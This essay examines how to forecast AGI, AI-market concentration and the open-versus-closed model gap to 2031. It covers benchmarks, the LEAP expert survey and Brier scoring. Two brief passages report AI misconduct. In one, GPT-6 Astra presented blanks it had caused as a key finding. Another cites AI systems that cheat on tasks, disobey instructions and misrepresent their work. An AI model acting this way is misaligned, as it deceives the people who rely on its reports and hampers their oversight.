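# Forecasting AGI, the concentration of AI development, and the contest between open and closed models

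## The three questions and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Nobody has settled whether developers can build it, or when. Two other open questions affect any AI plan that runs to about 2031: how few firms and states will develop AI, and whether the best models will be available for anyone to download or kept on their makers' computers. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British civil servants, lists all three among the highly uncertain matters that will most shape AI's future.

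People disagree even about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Two months later, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, rated Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as "almost" AGI. The definition it used covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, so even by that narrow standard the model fell short.

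### One purchase that depends on all three

A government might have to choose, early in 2027, how to obtain AI for its public services until 2031. It wants a system to sort letters, summarise case files and help clerks draft decisions on benefits. It could rent a closed model, which runs only on the developer's machines or a licensed host's, and pay for what it uses. It could download an open-weight model and run it in its own data centre. Or it could sign one-year contracts and pay more for the freedom to switch.

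The arrival date of AGI affects what the government should buy. If by 2029 AI can handle most of a benefits office's casework unaided, a drafting aid for clerks will have been the wrong purchase, and the government should have spent those years on appeal procedures and on deciding who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. If progress stalls, the drafting aid will keep paying for itself, and a government that reorganised its offices around the AI it expected will have wasted its money.

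Concentration affects both a buyer's bargaining power and the reliability of the service. A buyer with only two capable suppliers, both under one foreign government, mostly can't walk away from a bad offer, as a buyer with eight could. *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its June 2026 launch. The article comes from a small technology site and treats parts of the story as contested, and later Fable models have gone on general sale. Even so, such a withdrawal would have disrupted a benefits office that had moved its casework onto the model.

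The government would give up little by running its own open model if open models trail closed ones by a few months, but a lot if they trail by years. Renting also has a drawback, because a contract to 2031 would mostly cover models that don't exist yet. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' own announcements, gives the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2 as 9 November 2027, one year after its release.

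### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train the network, the developer splits a huge amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Further training then rewards useful answers and correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check.

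Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for the prediction stage is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, so a network of 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Data is whatever the network learns from. Algorithms are the design of the network and of the training procedure, and a better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute. These inputs can only partly substitute for one another. For example, a huge network gets little benefit from most of its size if it has too little text to learn from. Compute affects the concentration of AI development as well as capability, because few organisations can pay for the chips and electricity that the largest training runs need.

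### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can't distinguish between models when the tasks are far too hard or far too easy for all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Similarly, two strong recent models would both score very high on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best models approach the top score and the benchmark stops being useful for comparing them.

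Their remedy is to place every model and every benchmark on one scale:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b = 2$, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 88%, and a model one unit below it about 12%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they were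 never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of this work took place, publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

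Strictly speaking, one number cannot represent general ability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. It works better than one might expect because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension dominates the data, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains. But the differences that the single number leaves out can matter to a buyer. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The figures also change slightly between editions as Epoch adds data, and in November 2026 Epoch changed its statistical method to get better-justified margins of error, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

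The more serious worry is that benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models Epoch's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output as they would an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have sent every one of those tasks back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models under test. However, the team had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try.

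### Open-weight and closed models in practice

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Developers often don't publish the training data or code, so "open" means less here than it does for open-source software. Users are responsible for the running costs, security and replacing the model when it becomes outdated.

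With a closed model, the developer keeps the file, and customers send text over the internet and pay by the token. TecAdmin lists the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2 as 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. At that price, a million letters of 2,000 tokens each, with replies of 500 tokens, would cost 36,000 dollars, before any tokens the model uses for reasoning. That is very little for a ministry. The main drawback of a closed model is dependence on the developer, which decides who gets what. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse, to paying subscribers, and as Mythos to organisations that apply through its cybersecurity and life-science verification programmes.

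Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune harder for benchmarks than developers of closed models do. If so, the published gap between open and closed models is smaller than the real one.

### AI in December 2026

The leading AI model now changes within weeks. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 12 proprietary models between 7 October and 18 November, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI responded on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also quotes its results on ARC-AGI-3, a test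 built from unfamiliar puzzle games. It scored 100% with a provider-specific adapter and 70.3% on the standard set-up, a large difference to come from the software around a model. OpenAI classes the model as its first public release to reach the "High" level on its own scale for AI self-improvement, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard for an employee. Business demand is growing all the same. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of its own customers, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while all requests rose 1.4-fold.

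### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. The government's letter-sorting system poses a risk in his sense. Suppose officials test it on 10,000 old letters and it misroutes 2% of them. If next month's 50,000 letters resemble the old ones, officials can expect about 1,000 errors and hire people to fix them.

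Now suppose the officials ask how likely it is that a foreign government will order their supplier to withdraw its model before 2031. They know what the event would look like and agree that it would be bad, but they face uncertainty in Knight's sense, because Pritchard's account supplies only one case and they can't calculate a rate from that. Many statisticians would object that the officials can still name odds at which they'd bet, and that those odds are a probability like any other. The objection is reasonable, but the 2% came from 10,000 letters and the betting odds would come from one person's judgment, so the officials have much less reason to trust the odds until they learn how that person's earlier bets turned out.

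Deep uncertainty is worse still. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model of how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, which credits the idea to earlier work by the RAND researcher Robert Lempert and colleagues, adds the boundaries of the system to the list. AGI meets all of these conditions. Researchers disagree about whether more compute and data will be enough to produce it, so they lack a common model of the process and assign different probabilities. Even people who agreed on every fact might disagree about whether it would be good to let anyone download such a system.

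The Government Office for Science uses the term more strongly, for cases where even the range of possibilities is unknown, and holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Under RAND's definition, people can still publish probabilities for AGI, but others have no agreed reason to accept them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under such conditions, advice built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. This argument concerns how to use forecasts and leaves open whether some of them are good.

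### What "nobody can forecast this" might mean

People say it often, and they can mean at least three different things.

Some forecasts do exist. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and projected a model with a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. The Government Office for Science declines to attach likelihoods to its scenarios, but it does expect the frontier market to remain highly concentrated toward 2030.

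They may mean that the forecasts disagree. That is true, and it is to be expected when informed people can't agree on whether AGI is already here. One of the forecasts may still be excellent, but the government in the example can't tell which.

Or they may mean that no forecast has shown skill at this range. Skill means beating a simple rule, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing changes", over many questions whose answers are now known. Testing this version of the claim requires old forecasts, and the figures above allow a small start. Ho and colleagues measured a pace of 0.55 of their units a year, which converts to between 13 and 16 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score rose by 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. So the trend held for about a year, but it is only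 one trend, on an index of benchmark scores, and a government signing a contract to 2031 needs to know about the fifth year.

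## Wording the questions so that an answer can be scored

Suppose the government in the purchasing example asks an adviser whether AGI is achievable. If the adviser says yes and AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the adviser can say it is still on its way, and no later date will refute the answer either. An adviser who says no takes slightly more risk, because a working AGI would prove them wrong. But people would have to agree that it was AGI, and they can't agree even on whether the models of 2026 are.

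A scoreable question needs a closing date, a judge, and a threshold that separates yes from no. "By 31 December 2031, will most of these 200 named people agree that a system meeting this definition is on sale?" has all three. An adviser who answers 15% has committed to a probability that the government can score on 1 January 2032.

The wording of a prediction can decide whether it is scored as a hit or a miss. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It requires each prediction to have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The 2025 edition predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and that spending on AI-agent advertising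 would reach 5 billion dollars. Agents did start to buy things, but the 2026 edition could establish neither figure and recorded a miss. The 2025 edition also predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". The 2026 edition recorded a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in one ranking, for web development, in July 2026. That result would not have been enough if the prediction had specified "the main overall leaderboard".

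State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts, the last of which is just "AGI 2027." The report's team grades its own forecasts, but this one sets no threshold for what counts as AGI. The previous year's edition, reposted in Chinese as Benaich's *2025年人工智能现状报告* (2025), notes that AGI has no agreed meaning but uses the term for machines that could match people. That definition is too loose to settle an argument in December 2027. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, on the Korean blog Prism Agenda, Lee (2026) expects some people to say then that AGI is here and others that it is far off, with no way to prove either side wrong. Lee also suggests that leaving the definition out may be honest, because any definition partly determines the date. This defence is not very convincing, because a forecaster who can't choose between definitions can give a date for each.

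A question can also be easy to score but of little use to the government. The forecasting website Metaculus ran one called *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2025), and it closed as "No". Claims are public, so anyone can check whether a lab has made one, but a company may claim AGI to attract investors or avoid the word for legal reasons. Scoring a 2026 edition would have meant deciding whether OpenAI's "AGI era" was a claim to have built AGI.

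### Definitions of AGI in use

One of the most specific definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since summer 2025. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, superforecasters, and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range world events. Panelists give numerical forecasts and their reasons for them.

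Ordinary expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of whatever number or example a respondent sees first). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says LEAP addresses some of these problems because the institute questions the same people repeatedly. If different people answer each survey, a later date for AGI might only mean that more sceptics replied. The institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both the first and eighth waves of LEAP. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. A change in who replied can't explain that rise. However, asking the same people again doesn't fix a badly worded question.

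For the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

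"Every" is the strictest word in the definition. A system that beat almost all lawyers, programmers and caseworkers but failed at one obscure desk job would not count as AGI. The cost condition is looser. If a caseworker costs the benefits office 30 dollars an hour, a system that costs 150 dollars for the same work could still count, but the office would have little reason to buy it. The remaining 10% of tasks could also include the ones that matter most to the office, such as deciding on a disputed claim. The institute's own wording is inconsistent too. A footnote in the same article describes a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance applied to a more loosely defined range of work.

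Metaculus builds its two main AGI questions from tests. In the weaker version, one system has to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person), score 90% on common-sense puzzles of the WinoGrande type, do well on a school-leavers' mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The full version requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on academic questions and programming problems, and complete a robotics task in which it assembles a detailed model car from the instructions. LEAP leaves out physical work, so a system could meet LEAP's definition and still fail to assemble the car. A system could also pass every test in the weaker version and still be unable to do useful work in a benefits office.

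A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed in 2023 to replace the single threshold for AGI with levels. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The team put the ChatGPT of the time at the Emerging level. Using levels removes some false disagreements, since a person who says AGI has existed for years and another who says it is decades away may have different levels in mind. But a forecaster still has to supply a fixed set of tests, a date and a judge.

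The prediction-market question *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* (2025) uses the definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with a pass mark of 95%. The definition covers the core cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals often have. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it "is about human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they warn that it doesn't directly predict automation, so a minister who read the market's odds as the odds of automated casework would be misusing them.

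These differences can move a forecast by decades. In the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Effective Altruism Forum member Yarrow Bouchard cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median date for AGI differed by 69 years depending, essentially, on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". One of LEAP's researchers replied that the two might reasonably mean different things. Even if they do, a reader who sees only the date in a headline can't know which word the respondents saw.

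### What LEAP's forecast implies

The institute asked panelists for two things: the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expect this if it does happen. The median expert gave 80% for the first. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. To put it back, multiply:

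$$P(\text{by } Y) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } Y \mid \text{before 2100})$$

The chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so under this forecast the panel will more likely than not still be waiting then. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

For the contract to 2031, the answer is below 20%. The quartiles can't show whether it is 2% or 15%, a difference that would matter to a government.

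The multiplication is also only approximate, because it combines two medians that may come from different people. An invented panel of three shows how far off it can be:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying this panel's medians gives 40%, but the median panelist puts the probability at 16%. This panel exaggerates the problem, and only someone with LEAP's individual answers can work out how far off LEAP's real 40% is.

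The choice of judge also has drawbacks. Few of today's panelists will be alive in 2100, so the answer depends partly on whom the institute recruits. Strictly, the 80% is also the probability that the panel will vote that AGI has arrived, so a panelist who is sure that AGI will come but expects colleagues to keep denying it should give a low number.

### The error in LEAP's first wave

LEAP has already had trouble with this kind of question. In the first survey wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute then asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%. In November 2025 the institute published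 this average as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A share of votes is not a probability. Bouchard, who caught the mistake, compared it to an election in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. The vote share alone isn't enough to calculate that chance.

Another forum member, titotal, worked through the numbers. Take a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average expected share is

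$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

so 36% is her best answer if the institute scores squared errors, as it does. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks more likely. Her real opinion, 23%, is never the right thing to write down. Hardly anyone would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and the question alone ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it.

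Bouchard had trouble persuading the institute and handed the argument over to titotal, who had more success. By 2 December the institute had corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The new text describes the question accurately, but the number is still unreliable because nobody knows which question each panelist thought they were answering. The 23% shouldn't be cited as a probability of rapid progress.

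The institute had a good reason for the strange format. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. If they do, the institute couldn't score a plain question about progress, but it could still count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, also objected that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error doesn't undermine the rest. titotal proposes asking panelists two separate questions, what chance they give to rapid progress and what they expect the panel to say. The first answer shows what they believe, and the institute can score the second.

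Rewording the results doesn't answer Bouchard's original complaint. Even in the slow scenario, household robots load dishwashers in some homes and AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. With nothing slower on the list, respondents may have taken this as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could still choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. That is a fair point about what the options meant, but it doesn't show that the list had no influence on the answers. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds next to examples such as lightning strikes.

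### The Brier score

Once a question has closed, the usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. (Some publishers add up both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

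Lower scores are better, and a forecaster can expect the lowest score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.30, and if she hedges at 50%, it is 0.25.

However, a score says little about a forecaster unless it covers many questions. Suppose the government asks three questions, on AGI, concentration and open models, and each event has a 70% chance, independently of the others. A skilled forecaster answers 70% each time and an uninformed one answers 50%. The skilled forecaster scores better only if at least two of the events happen, so the uninformed one wins 22% of the time. A bluffer who answers 100% each time gets a perfect score 34% of the time. Over a hundred such questions, the uninformed forecaster would win about 1% of the time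 and the bluffer would almost never get a perfect score.

Real differences in skill can be smaller than in this example. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on a standard set of forecasting questions, the superforecasters' median answers scored 0.111 and the general public's 0.145, a gap of 0.034. If the gap on a single question typically varies by about 0.2 either way, the average over three questions has a standard error of about 0.12, more than three times the 0.034 gap. Over 200 questions, the standard error falls to 0.014. Researchers use roughly that many questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) used 200 to compare 500 members of the public with 39 superforecasters, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes contests with about 100 to 300.

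The government's three questions are a worse test of forecasters than three unrelated ones, because a single event could decide them all. If progress stalled, AGI would be late and open models would have time to catch up, which would probably also spread capability among more developers. The results also arrive in 2031, when the contract is ending. To learn whom to trust before then, the government needs dozens of smaller questions that close every few months. LEAP has some of these, and they can provide feedback quickly. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

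### Three questions to 2031

The long questions are still the ones the government cares about, and it can word them so that somebody will be able to score them:

1. By 31 December 2031, will more than half of the LEAP panelists who respond agree that AGI exists, under the two conditions of the 2026 definition?
2. On 31 December 2031, will three or fewer developers have a model within five points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)?
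3. On 31 December 2031, will the best open-weight model have an ECI score at least as high as the best closed model had on 31 December 2030?

The panel's vote settles the AGI question, so the government should name a substitute panel now in case LEAP closes. It should also ask each forecaster the plain question, as titotal suggests.

For concentration, the threshold of three developers matches the present frontier, which *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the index launched, a five-point lead meant roughly double the time horizon, so a developer more than five points behind the leader is arguably no substitute for it. Companies under common ownership should count as one. The question covers only developers of top models, and chips and data centres need their own measures.

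A yes on the open-model question would mean that open models trail closed ones by a year or less, at least on benchmarks. "Open-weight" has to mean that anyone can download the model without the developer's approval, or a release to selected partners would count. Because ECI scores change between editions, the judge of both ECI questions should take every score from the edition current on the closing date. If Epoch has stopped publishing the index by then, both questions are void.

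## Weighing whether current methods can reach AGI

The LEAP panel's 2031 vote on whether AGI exists will depend partly on a technical dispute. Some researchers think developers can build AGI by scaling up and refining current methods. Others think these methods lack something that more computing power won't supply. An adviser can't settle the dispute for the government, but can ask what each side's view implies should have happened by now, and whether it has.

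### The case that scaling is enough

Pre-training, in which a network learns to predict text, has steadily improved models for years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch's data that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. That is about 4.5 points for a doubling and about 15 for a tenfold increase. Algorithms have improved too. The training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and one standard estimate is that the compute needed for any given capability falls by two-thirds a year.

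These figures are roughly consistent. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth of 4.5-fold would add about 10 points a year to the index, and algorithms that triple in efficiency each year would add another 7. The total of 17 is close to the roughly 15 points a year that the top score gained between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, rewards the model for solutions that a computer has checked. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can go beyond what people have written down.

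Developers can also spend more compute when somebody uses the model, by letting it reason for longer or try several solutions. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from a 2023 study that imply a developer could match a model trained with ten times the compute by using roughly 10 to 90 times as much compute on each answer. The extra expense might be worthwhile for a mathematician who needs one proof, but not for a benefits office sending a million routine letters.

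Together these methods have beaten tests that looked very hard a short time before. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was also scoring well on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Its co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whose companies make some of the systems it describes.

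The case for scaling would seriously weaken if the top ECI score stalled while developers kept multiplying their compute, but that hasn't happened. It would also weaken if scores kept rising and the models got no better at ordinary work. Epoch's trials of models on its own office work give mixed evidence on this.

### What the present methods may lack

Current language models generally lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. After six months in a benefits office, a caseworker knows which forms confuse people and which colleague to ask about them. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it picks up during a day's work is lost unless a program saves it as notes and feeds them back in later. Notes might be a good enough substitute for continual learning. Testing this would mean leaving a model in one job for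 half a year and seeing whether it improves as a new employee does. Epoch's office tasks are too short to show this.

Reinforcement learning also leaves a gap in tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily check whether a letter refusing someone's benefits was clear and fair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which improve AI research itself, from the "broad" ones that the rest of the economy needs. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to rise rapidly in the near term. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where feedback comes from slow and noisy experiments. This objection would lose its force if models improved as fast at casework as at programming. The difference between the benchmark results and Epoch's office trials suggests that they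 haven't so far, although a few trials at one research organisation are weak evidence.

Current methods may also fall short in the physical world. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine needs a "world model", an internal simulation it can use to predict the results of its actions. He doubts that predicting text will produce one. A language model that planned well in unfamiliar environments would be evidence against his view, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores provide some evidence of this, though only in very simple environments. LeCun could be right about robots without affecting the 2031 vote, because LEAP's definition excludes physical work.

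### Originality and reliability

François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, objects to inferring intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. A high score on unfamiliar games is evidence against the claim that present methods can't learn anything new. It is weaker evidence that they learn efficiently, because a person comes to the games with far less training than GPT-6.2 Astra had.

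Original insight is the same problem at a higher level, but here the evidence has weakened the sceptics' case somewhat. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Other work cited by Cunningham and colleagues still finds weaknesses both in choosing what to work on and in carrying it out. The claim that AI would never contribute an idea to research was wrong, but whether AI can produce an idea that founds a new line of research is still open.

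Reliability matters most on long jobs. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't notice its own mistakes, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for current models, which can test their work and go back to correct it. METR's 80% time horizon has risen to about three hours, which is evidence that reliability is improving. But Chan and colleagues report that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that users can't fully trust deep learning systems, and recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He could argue that today's agents succeed partly because of this combination, since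 they write and run ordinary computer code.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling was unlikely to reach AGI. Respondents who doubted scaling could still expect somebody to invent what is missing, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of experts don't expect AGI, as people sometimes claim. The result also depends on what each person counted as scaling. The success of reinforcement learning could support the doubts of someone who had only larger pre-training runs in mind, but it would have to weaken the doubts of someone who included reinforcement learning. The survey came out before GPT-5 and later developments, so it is a weak guide to what the same people would say now.

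### Inputs that could run short before 2031

Scaling also has to be affordable and physically possible. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 7 ECI points a year on the figures above, a bit under half the earlier pace. Even that may be too high, because many algorithmic improvements may only help if training runs keep getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones.

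**Chips** limit how long the present growth can last. The world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the largest training runs have been growing. A developer can make up the difference for a while by moving chips from experiments to the final run. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs. If its chips grew 3.3-fold a year from then on and its final runs 4.5-fold, those runs would take up nearly 90% of its research compute by 2031, leaving very little for the experiments that improve the next model. Training runs will therefore probably have to slow to the pace of the chips before then, unless developers buy a growing share of the world's supply. The slowdown would be mild, at about two ECI points a year.

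**Power** limits where the chips can run. A large data centre needs a grid connection or its own power plant, which can take years to build, and local opposition adds delay. In the first three months of 2026, opponents stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to The Economist, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancelled projects can move elsewhere, so this looks more like a delay than a hard limit, but losing two years would use up much of the time until 2031.

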